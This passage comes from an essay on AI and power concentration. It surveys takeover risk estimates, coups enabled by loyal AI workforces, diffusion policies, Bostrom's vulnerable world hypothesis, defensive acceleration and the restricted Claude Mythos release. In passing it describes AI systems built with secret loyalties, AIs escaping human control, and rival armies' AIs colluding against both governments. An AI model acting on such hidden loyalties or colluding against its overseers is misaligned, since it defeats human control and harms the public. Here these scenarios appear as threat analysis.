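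He adds that companies can now sell the use of a product without giving up control of it. Someone who bought a loom could take it apart and build another. Attackers could reuse pieces of Stuxnet because they had the code. A customer of an online AI service receives only answers, and the company can change or withdraw the service at any time. Some diffusion continues because a rival can train its own model on those answers, but the rival learns less than it would from the model itself.

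The speed of progress also affects how much a lead matters. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, she argues, the same few months could become an enormous difference in ability. For example, if the leader is three months ahead and some measure of ability doubles every four months, the leader's AI is about 1.7 times as good as its rival's. If ability doubles every two weeks instead, a rival that copies just as quickly is still three months behind, but the leader's AI is about 90 times as good.

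Cotra concludes that only the leader's own AI might then be good enough to defend against the leader's AI, so armies and police forces would depend on one company. Her argument requires the acceleration to last for many doublings. The acceleration could stop early if progress came to depend on new chip factories or slow experiments, which the leader cannot build or run much faster than anyone else.

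A leading power also needs people to carry out its orders, and they may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this check. The head of a government or company could have a workforce of AI systems loyal to that person alone. Someone could also build secret loyalties into systems that others believed they controlled. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves. This becomes easier as rising costs drive out smaller developers and automated research lets the leading developer move ahead without hiring anyone.

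*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower problem that competition between companies would not solve. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over these roles, that reason disappears. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would depend less on its citizens, much as Yarvin's realm with a data centre would. Organisations that insisted on keeping humans in charge would lose out to those that did not. So even if a hundred companies and two hundred states balanced one another, ordinary people could still have no influence over any of them.

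Kulveit and colleagues may underrate how long people can hold on to power they already have. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments take great care not to offend them, because they vote. But pensioners' power depends on democratic institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and the state.

### Where AI is concentrated now

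In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a map by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen that draws on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and the training of the largest AI models remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist at every other layer of the industry.

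*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reports that in 2026 Nvidia has 83 per cent of the market for AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and three firms hold over two-thirds of the computing power. A country can switch its hospitals from one AI model to another in a few weeks, but it cannot build a rival to TSMC that quickly.

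These companies also depend on one another. Nvidia designs chips but relies on TSMC to make them, and TSMC does not train leading AI models. As long as different companies control different layers, each can hold the others back. A single owner of all the layers, or a government able to command all the owners, would face no such resistance.

The Decentralization Research Center also concludes that the alternatives do not have to match the best models. This is true of much ordinary work. A clinic that wants help with its records may be better off with a modest model that it controls than with a far more capable one that a foreign company can switch off. It is much less true of defence, where a system has to withstand the best attacker. The evidence comes largely from people who build the alternatives and wrote the three case studies themselves, so it is stronger evidence that such systems exist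 than that many people will choose them.

### Ways to make technology spread

Buterin no longer trusts diffusion to happen fast enough by itself, and wants governments and independent developers to force it. He discusses several ways to do this, and the leading power has a reason to resist each one.

Interoperability rules require competing products to work together. For example, the European Union made manufacturers of phones and many other devices adopt the same charging socket. The rules matter more where a product becomes more useful as more people join. If 900 of Lower Town's fishermen use one messaging service and 100 use another, a newcomer will choose the larger one even if it is worse. Once messages can pass between the two, the larger service loses the advantage of its size. Its owner therefore has reason to delay, cite security risks, or provide a connection that barely works.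 Some of the security risks will be real, and a regulator may find it hard to tell which. In AI the gain would be smaller, since ChatGPT and Claude are, in Cotra's view, already fairly interchangeable. The rules could still help people whose AI assistant holds years of their records, by letting them take those records to a competitor.

Technology transfer requires the leader to share what it knows. China long admitted foreign companies to some industries only if they worked with a local partner, who learned from them. A company accepts such terms if it expects to earn more from the market than it loses by sharing its knowledge. A company that would earn 50 coins a year in Middle Town and lose 30 by training a competitor there will come, but if it would lose 80, it will stay away or bring older technology. Large countries have more valuable markets, so they can demand far more than small communities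 can. The leader's own government may also forbid the transfer, as the United States has done with advanced AI chips for China.

Governments can also help knowledge spread by refusing to enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Employers dislike losing knowledge this way, but they can't easily prevent it, because people remember what they learned. The policy is much less effective if machines do most of the research.

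Buterin's most original suggestion is to tax closed products at a rate that depends on how much of the technology the seller keeps secret. A company that published everything would pay nothing. The tax resembles the European Union's charge on imports whose production emits a lot of carbon. A company that owes 20 coins a year will publish its designs if secrecy earns it 10 coins, but will pay the tax and keep them secret if secrecy earns it 30. The tax is therefore least effective against the secrets that give a leader its largest advantage. A higher rate would lead companies to publish more of these secrets, but if it rose too far, a company would leave the market instead. Officials would also have to measure secrecy, which would be difficult because a company could publish thousands of pages and leave out the few that matter. Still, the revenue from companies that stay closed could help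 their rivals catch up.

The last method needs no cooperation from the leader. Developers can build products that work with an existing product or service without its owner's permission, which the writer Cory Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability. Examples include cheap ink cartridges for another company's printer and repair shops that the manufacturer has not approved. On a social network, an independent program could show people their friends' posts without the advertisements or the owner's choice of what comes first. The owner can respond by suing, closing accounts or changing its software every week. Developers therefore need laws that protect them, and the owner will lobby against those laws. AI may help developers, because a system that can read a screen and click like a person is hard to block without also blocking customers. But an independent program controls only how people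 see the service, so it is useless if the owner closes the service.

All of these methods apply only to what the leader sells or shows to outsiders. They don't cover an AI system that a company uses only internally, which could be its most powerful one. Cotra suggests two rules to fill this gap. Companies would have to sell any model they use themselves, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. A third party would check that they complied.

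The rule on sales would keep a company from secretly gaining a large lead. But it would need a price cap, or the company could charge more than anyone could pay. The rule would also put dangerous abilities on sale; if it were strict, Anthropic could no longer keep the less restricted version of its newest model from the general public. Training models to obey the law protects people from the company, but not from a government that can rewrite the law.

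Buterin's remedies share this weakness, because most of them rely on a government. A government can force a company to share its technology, but nobody can easily force the strongest government to do so. Small states can still copy its technology, recruit its people and jointly tax its exports, as long as they remain strong enough to withstand retaliation.

### How likely is a takeover by a few?

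It therefore matters a great deal whether the main danger comes from companies or from governments. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, estimates a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and reliably does what the people in charge of it intend.

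Most of these scenarios involve a president, prime minister or dictator. The two most likely are that an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI and that an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Scenarios that involve only the head of a company have a combined probability of about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. nonplus considers them less likely because a company must first get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

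nonplus says openly that the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are themselves gut estimates. Such models are very sensitive. If a takeover needs four steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 24 per cent. At 60 per cent per step it is 13 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is 41 per cent. Few people could say with confidence which of these is right for an event that has never happened. The 23 per cent is therefore best read as one informed person's judgement that the danger is serious.

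The assumptions also exclude AI systems that escape human control, since they would not do what anyone intended, and less extreme concentrations of power. A ruling party with a thousand leaders could end all self-government on Earth and still not count. So even if the estimate of 23 per cent is right, the chance that a plural world fails could be much higher.

The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because readers can examine the argument behind it, which is that governments have armies and companies so far do not. Cotra is more worried about companies than nonplus is, because she thinks a company that kept its best AI to itself might develop weapons that threatened even the American military. Linch, who commented on her essay, thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully take over the AI companies, with dangers of its own. If nonplus and Linch are right,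 taxes on closed products and rules about sockets address the smaller part of the problem. An alliance between a president and a company is especially hard to guard against, since people normally count on the government to restrain the company.

Davidson and colleagues propose guarding against this danger without depending on a single authority. They want clear rules on the legitimate use of AI, technical measures that make the systems follow those rules, and several independent bodies with enough access to prevent a coup. An army's AI, for example, could refuse orders to arrest members of parliament, and inspectors from both parliament and the courts could check that nobody had removed this restriction. These safeguards work only if they are in place before anyone attempts a coup, because a leader who already controlled the AI could dismiss the inspectors.

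### One AI or many

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues against people who would accept a singleton to avoid the dangers of a race. He compares two visions of a safe future. In one, the most trustworthy developers are the first to build a single, extremely powerful AI, and everybody's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the other, almost everyone has access to powerful AI from many sources, and people are safe because they can check and resist one another.

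Naam prefers many AIs because plural societies have done more for their people's freedom and welfare, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He expects many AIs to lead to accidents and crimes, as the printing press and the internet did, but thinks the benefits will outweigh them. He argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of tyranny, while the fear of runaway AI rests mainly on thought experiments. He therefore asks for extremely strong evidence from anyone who wants to give up the plural world.

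In an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he contrasts AI models with operating systems. Customers of an operating system find it hard to switch because their programs run only on that system, but he thinks they can change AI models with almost no difficulty, which makes a lasting monopoly less likely. Several competing companies with closed models are much safer than one, and models that anyone can download add protection. Wide access also helps defenders, who can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own websites. He would like developers to use one another's AIs to check their own.

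History gives strong reason not to trust a single ruler to stay benevolent. Naam, who was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and grew up with his family's stories about it, stresses that the proposed cures for misuse of AI could themselves lead to totalitarianism. But history may be a poor guide to how plural societies will fare in the future. They survived when no small group could destroy them and when rulers needed workers and soldiers, and both conditions may be changing.

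The economic argument also covers only part of the problem. Customers who can easily switch prevent a company from overcharging them, but they can't influence a company that stops selling its best model or a government that never sold one. The checks between AIs might fail as well. Cotra points out that developers train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the systems could develop similar faults. She worries that the AIs running two rival armies might cooperate against both governments.

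Rod Deyo, who commented on Naam's essay, agrees that many models are more likely than one but sees no reason to expect anything good from that. He compares it to a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison applies to any ability that helps attackers much more than defenders, though it is unfair to most uses of AI, which heal, teach and build as well as harm. Because Buterin is concerned about technologies that favor attackers, he combines diffusion with defensive acceleration, his strategy of speeding up protective technologies.

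Naam says he would change his mind if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That makes his position reasonable to argue with, but the test is narrow, because a model that could not destroy humanity by itself might still enable a small group to do so.

### Giving everyone an AI

Michael Dickens shares Naam's fear of concentrated power but doubts that many AIs will remain in balance. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default end liberal democracy, even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. Today the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. With superintelligence, people would keep their freedoms only if whoever controlled it let them.

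He would prefer a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. As a fallback, he considers giving everyone their own AI. If a single AI were under democratic control instead, a majority could use it to force everybody to live in the same way, which gives pluralists a reason to prefer many AIs.

Whoever builds superintelligence first may decide not to share it, so Dickens sketches a gradual process. Everyone first gets a capable assistant well short of superintelligence. The leading developer then makes an improvement too small to let the new AI defeat all the old ones combined, and everyone receives the improved version before the next step begins. A developer who withheld a new version would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it would lose.

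How small the steps in AI quality must be depends on who owns the computers. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer's strength is its computing power multiplied by the quality of its AI. If a developer has 10 per cent of the world's computing power and everyone else still uses the old AI, its new AI must be less than nine times as good for it to stay weaker than the others combined. With 40 per cent, the limit is only 1.5 times. Three firms hold over two-thirds of the computing power, so the largest must have at least 22 per cent, and its limit is at most about 3.5 times.

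These limits assume that everybody else fights together. In Patchwork, each realm was tempted to leave a war to the others, and the owners of personal AIs would face the same temptation. If only a third of the others' computing power joined the fight, the developer with 10 per cent could win once its AI was three times as good, and the developer with 40 per cent could win without any improvement.

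Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working. He also doubts it is easier than a pause. Somebody would have to keep progress slow enough for each step to stay small, so major countries would still need a binding treaty, a way to monitor AI chips, and something like a remote switch to shut down any data centre whose owner broke the rules.

That switch should worry a pluralist, because whoever controlled it could disable every rival's AI and come close to being a singleton. One answer is to divide the key, as Yarvin wanted to do for shareholders' control of weapons, so that data centres shut down only if, say, seven governments out of ten agree. Four governments acting together could then block a shutdown, and seven could impose one on the other three. The treaty would also have to specify when the seven may use the switch, and no higher court could hold them to it.

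Dickens also raises problems that he thinks people neglect. A balance between people protects only those who are part of it. Factory-farmed chickens won't each get a superintelligent assistant, so animals and any conscious machines would still depend on the goodwill of others. The children in Kukathas's archipelago are in a similar position, because they live under an arrangement that adults made with one another.

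He also fears that many superintelligent agents with different goals might fight wars with each other, take revenge, or threaten to torture someone to get their way, and then carry out the threat to make their next one believable. Keeping them equally strong would not prevent this, because an agent can hurt someone its rival cares about without being stronger than that rival.

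## Defence when many actors can cause catastrophe

A group far too weak to rule the world might still be able to wreck it. A balance between great powers does not reduce this danger, and the diffusion that maintains the balance also spreads the means of destruction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if almost anyone could obtain those means.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

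Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it could not uninvent one if it did.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. In that world, Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the dismissed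 physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Eventually extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

The hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. A vulnerable world in this sense need not face extinction. The default condition has three features:

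- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its gravest problems of cooperation, especially where states believe their security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

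Yarvin's Patchwork would have the second and third features. It would also have the first, unless every realm watched its residents as closely as his imagined San Francisco does. Alexander's UniGov could stop a war between islands, but it has no way to monitor every workshop on them.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
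| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by using destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many actors gain by doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance |
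| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, though only up to a point |

Hidden dangers have surprised experts before. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation rather than the earlier one of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

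### Bostrom's remedy and his caveats

Ending all invention would make the world safe from black balls, but Bostrom considers the resulting permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe. Making people less malicious would help little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone. If the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere within a range of four orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing attackers covers only 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about 7.5 per cent of the range.

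He therefore turns to preventive policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Every country would have to do something similar, since one unwatched laboratory could start a pandemic that killed billions. A state that refused because it valued privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community". The same would apply to the farmers of Middle Town if their religion forbade them to wear cameras.

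Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is not. He also offers no judgement on whether the benefits of surveillance and world government outweigh their dangers, including the dangers of a bad singleton, which he had already identified. The investor Peter Thiel fears a world government more than the risks it would prevent.

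The powers Bostrom has in mind could be limited to stopping acts that nearly everybody condemns and settling conflicts that could devastate civilisation. But his argument does not require whoever holds them to be legitimate, so a superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough. He also thinks the system might have to exist before anyone knows what threat it will face, because there could be only hours or days of warning.

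In his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs or computers. He also worries that reasoning from unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. It is fair to ask for data from people who say the danger is already growing. But Bostrom's urn could produce a black ball without any earlier trend, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against him. For the same reason, it is hard to say what evidence could show that the world is safe.

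### The arithmetic of many actors

The calculation for the 100 virus laboratories works for any number of actors. If each of *n* actors has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster in any one year, the probability of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If defence stops a given share of attempts, *p* falls in proportion. With *p* at 0.1 per cent before any defence, the results are:

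| Actors | Attempts stopped | Chance of disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 1% |
| 1,000 | none | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 1% |

A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts offsets a hundredfold increase in the number of actors. If the technology then reaches a thousand times as many people, the defence would have to stop 99.999 per cent of attempts to keep the risk from rising. Risk also accumulates over time, so a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year becomes a chance of about 63 per cent over a century.

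Well-meaning actors can also cause catastrophe. Bostrom points out that when many of them can each take a step alone, one is likely to misjudge it. If 100 scientists know of a dangerous result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes is over 99 per cent.

Assuming that actors' risks are independent can greatly overstate the chance of disaster. Suppose a recipe for a pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of working. If it works, each of 1,000 actors has a 1 per cent chance of using it in any year, and if it doesn't, nobody can do any harm. Each actor's risk in the first year is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of disaster that year is about 10 per cent, instead of 63 per cent with independent risks, because all the actors depend on the same recipe working. Over a decade the chance remains about 10 per cent,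 whereas independent risks would make disaster almost certain.

When devastation takes many attacks, attacks that share a cause are more dangerous than independent ones. If 1,000 people each have a 10 per cent chance of destroying a city, and decide independently, they will destroy about 100 cities and practically never as many as 200. If they all follow the same leader, who has a 10 per cent chance of giving the order, the average is the same, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they destroy 1,000 cities. Defences can also fail together. An attacker who finds a gap can tell the others about it, and a system that used to stop 99 per cent of attempts may then stop hardly any.

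The formula also treats all actors alike. Suppose 990 of them each have a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent and the other ten each have a risk of 10 per cent. The chance of disaster is then 68 per cent, but stopping those ten would cut it to 9 per cent. This supports some of Bostrom's more modest proposals, such as background checks on laboratory staff and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored suppliers. These measures work as long as the dangerous people must pass through a few places where someone can check them.

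### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) looked for protection that would not depend on a ruler. He proposed speeding up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, a strategy he called d/acc. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential". "Differential" refers to Bostrom's 2002 proposal to develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

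Buterin also argues that free government does best where defence is easy. Switzerland can leave much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, whereas the open Eurasian steppe has been the opposite of a political utopia. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to accept a strong protector, who may then stay in power. But North Korea is mountainous too, and better defences would do nothing for people trapped inside a cruel community, because outsiders who cannot invade it cannot liberate them either.

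He divides defence into four domains. In the large-scale physical domain, he is more interested in infrastructure that keeps working after an attack than in missile shields. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so a town with its own food and electricity would lose fewer people. Settlements on other planets would offer the same kind of protection on a larger scale.

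Biological defence includes air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, sewage monitoring, and vaccines that people can make locally within a month of an outbreak. These measures work without identifying the attacker, because they reduce the number of people each patient infects. For example, if each patient would otherwise infect 3 people, filters might halve that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then avoid infecting anyone by wearing masks or staying at home, the number falls to 0.6. A hundred cases would lead to 60 more, then 36, and the outbreak would end after about 250. But if a pathogen were designed so that each patient infects 10 people, the same measures would only reduce that to 2, and the disease would keep spreading.

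Cyber defence protects computers and what people do with them. Buterin's examples include secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate each program from the rest of the machine, and zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof could let someone show a website that they are a citizen of a country without revealing who they are. Better security also gives police less reason to spy on everybody to catch a few hackers.

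Information defence deals with cases where people disagree about who the attacker is, as often happens with false or misleading claims. Buterin likes Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows readers a correction if people from different political camps approve of it. Its approval rule resembles Weyl's principle that agreement between people who usually disagree should count for more.

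Defences such as air filters also protect visitors who do not pay for them, so building owners have too little reason to buy them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that markets often supply too little safety for this reason, and that Buterin does not specify how to change them. Buterin later admitted that quadratic funding, his answer to such problems, had tended to become a popularity contest that neglected useful but less visible projects. He has since proposed that jurors compare projects two at a time, while competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of other projects.

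### Liability and a pause button

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) replies to Bostrom's freedom tag by arguing that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He points out that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. The origin of the virus remains disputed, but the organization's delay shows that one authority's mistake can mislead everyone who relies on it.

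Buterin found another criticism more compelling, that filters and secure software might take decades to spread, whereas superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years. He accepts that the world would then also have to slow down dangerous technology. His first choice is legal liability for harm, including liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. A hospital would then have a reason to secure its computers, because it would have to pay if they were badly protected and an AI used them in an attack. But Buterin thinks armies are most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own armies from such rules.

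If liability proved too weak, Buterin would equip large AI computers with a chip that stops working unless three international bodies sign an approval every week. He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Each approval would cover all the machines or none, so any of the three bodies could stop them all by refusing to sign, but no government could exempt its own. That makes the power harder to abuse than the switch in Dickens's treaty, which could shut down one country's data centres and spare another's. Buterin regards the pause as temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

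### Shields that watch one another

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann accept in their book *Gaming the Future* that some threats may call for surveillance and force, but they try to prevent any single actor from controlling them. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the book, warns against both a world in which a few people can kill everyone and a world government strong enough to stop them. Such a government's power would attract people who wanted to misuse it, and blackmailers would threaten the officials who did not. States that saw such a government coming might start a war to prevent it.

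The alternative is called a multipolar active shield. Sensors monitor for signs of dangerous activity, and robots stop it. Several rival parties own different parts of the system, and each part monitors the others as well as the public. In the valley, each town would have sensors in the other two towns' laboratories. If Upper Town tampered with its part to build a weapon, Middle Town and Lower Town would work together to shut that part down.

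To protect privacy, the sensors would encrypt what they recorded and reveal it only when it met criteria agreed in advance. The chapter borrows a comparison with a bomb-sniffing dog, which barks if it finds explosives and otherwise reveals nothing about what is in the bag. Advances in cryptography make such a system more plausible, because a computer can now check encrypted data for a match without decrypting it.

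The Foresight Institute chapter acknowledges that rivals can see when one part of the shield uses force but can't easily see it leaking secrets. An organisation that can watch everyone also has little reason to limit its own powers, and the United States has already rejected a modest system of this kind. William Binney, a senior official at the National Security Agency, developed ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections.

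The transition is harder still, because a party that installed its part of the shield early might be able to disarm the others, which would give each a reason to strike first. The chapter offers no simple answer and expresses a "great fear" that the shield would amount to a permanent military takeover. Once in place, the shield would still depend, like Dickens's plan, on the other parties acting together against a rogue.

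Bostrom starts from the opposite direction but similarly suggests that a surveillance system might need the consent of several independent parties to operate and show each official only what they need to see. In both designs machines watch nearly everybody, but the designs differ in who may act on what the machines find. Neither leaves much room for a community like Middle Town that does not want the machines at all.

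### Where defence may lose

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, so defences that limit the damage of a successful attack are more dependable than those that only try to prevent one. Clean air and stored food can help a city survive some successful attacks, but they would not save it from a nuclear explosion, and Bostrom doubts that any technology could protect against nuclear weapons.

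*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that information is easy to copy and hard to destroy, and describes this as a protection for the truth. The same property makes a recipe for a pathogen just as hard to suppress, because a government would have to erase every copy and an attacker needs only one.

Some defences also help attackers. In 2011 two laboratories produced a form of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Such research is meant to help scientists prepare for pandemics, but it can create viruses that could cause one. Dugway Proving Ground, an American military site, accidentally sent live anthrax to laboratories in eight states. A few missiles in well-protected silos deter a surprise attack, but a large number could let their owner destroy the other side's missiles first. Buterin concedes that people will sometimes disagree about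 whether a technology is defensive.

The other weakness is that defences take time to prepare. If cases of a new disease double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in the month that Buterin allows for making a vaccine. If filters slow the doubling to once every ten days, 100 cases become only 800. But the filters must already be in place when the disease arrives, and fitting them to every school, office and bus would take years, so people would have to pay for them long before they could see the need.

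### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic chose which defenders would get a head start on repairing software flaws that AI can find. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and shared it with eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with over 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to 100 million dollars' worth of free use. It expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted the flaws repaired first.

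*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners, about 50 of them, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishes two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and building an exploit that uses it to break in. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in building exploits (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), but its advantage in finding flaws was much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 partner organisations rose to 262 per cent above their 2025 level in May, but the partners were also spending far more on the search. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program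 that other AI tools had already examined, and raised four false alarms.

Some experts doubted Anthropic's motives, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier. His *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* suggests that the company lacked the computing power for a general release and presented the limited release as a precaution. He points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, had performed about as well as Mythos in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. But Epoch AI explains that some comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos, while others used tests that both models had nearly mastered. On harder tests, the version that the partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

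The head start was short in any case. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that pace. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries that share intelligence, warned about AI and cyberattacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from malicious people.

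Outsiders also gained from the restricted release, because when a partner repairs Linux or a web browser, everybody who installs the update is safer. But a hospital in Lower Town that relies on its own unusual software gets no such update, and it could not use Mythos to look for flaws. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes companies and governments around the world clamouring for access to the new models. All eleven large partners were based in the United States, and Anthropic presented the project partly as a reason for America and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Communities elsewhere had to trust a foreign company's choice. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

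Naam's wide access would have avoided this inequality, but it would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day. The events of 2026 don't settle which policy is better. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) found security experts fairly calm a month after the release. But few people could use Mythos at the time, so their calm is weak evidence about open access to it. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence because it was generally available and led to no catastrophe, but it was worse than Mythos at building exploits. Access alone may not be enough to protect small communities, since early users told Axios that skilled people still had to direct the models and check their results.

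Buterin hopes for a more lasting advantage. In May 2026 he argued that AI would make formal verification much more common, as Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reports. Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form that a computer can check, that a program does what its designers specified. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes his plan to verify a small core of each system and isolate the less important parts, so that a flaw in one of them cannot spread. Even an attacker with a better AI cannot find a flaw that a correct proof has ruled out, though the designers may have specified the wrong thing or forgotten a danger.

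If this works, defenders of software could win for good, because a verified program can be copied to every computer almost for free. Defenders against biological threats can't update eight billion people's bodies this way, so a few months' head start would protect a much smaller share of people than of computers.

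## How differences between communities last, fade or harden

Communities can survive every attack and still lose what made them different. Suppose the young people of Middle Town spend their evenings with the same films, games and AI companions as everyone else in the valley. After two generations the shops open on the day of rest, and few people remember why they used to close. The valley still has three councils, but the people they govern now live in much the same way. Suppose instead that the elders see this coming, cut the cables and lock the gates. Middle Town then keeps its way of life, but a girl who would rather live in Lower Town can't get there.

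### Garden, wall and world

In *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall* (Hanson, 2020), the economist Robin Hanson imagines the human quarter of a vast city whose other inhabitants are aliens. Humans find the aliens hard to understand and can't simply trust them, but the city usually keeps the peace. The quarter is too small to support itself, so many of its residents work in organisations that aliens run. Hanson applies this picture to any utopia, which has a garden (the life its members share inside), a world (the larger society, with rules that everyone tries to influence) and a wall (the way it deals with outsiders).

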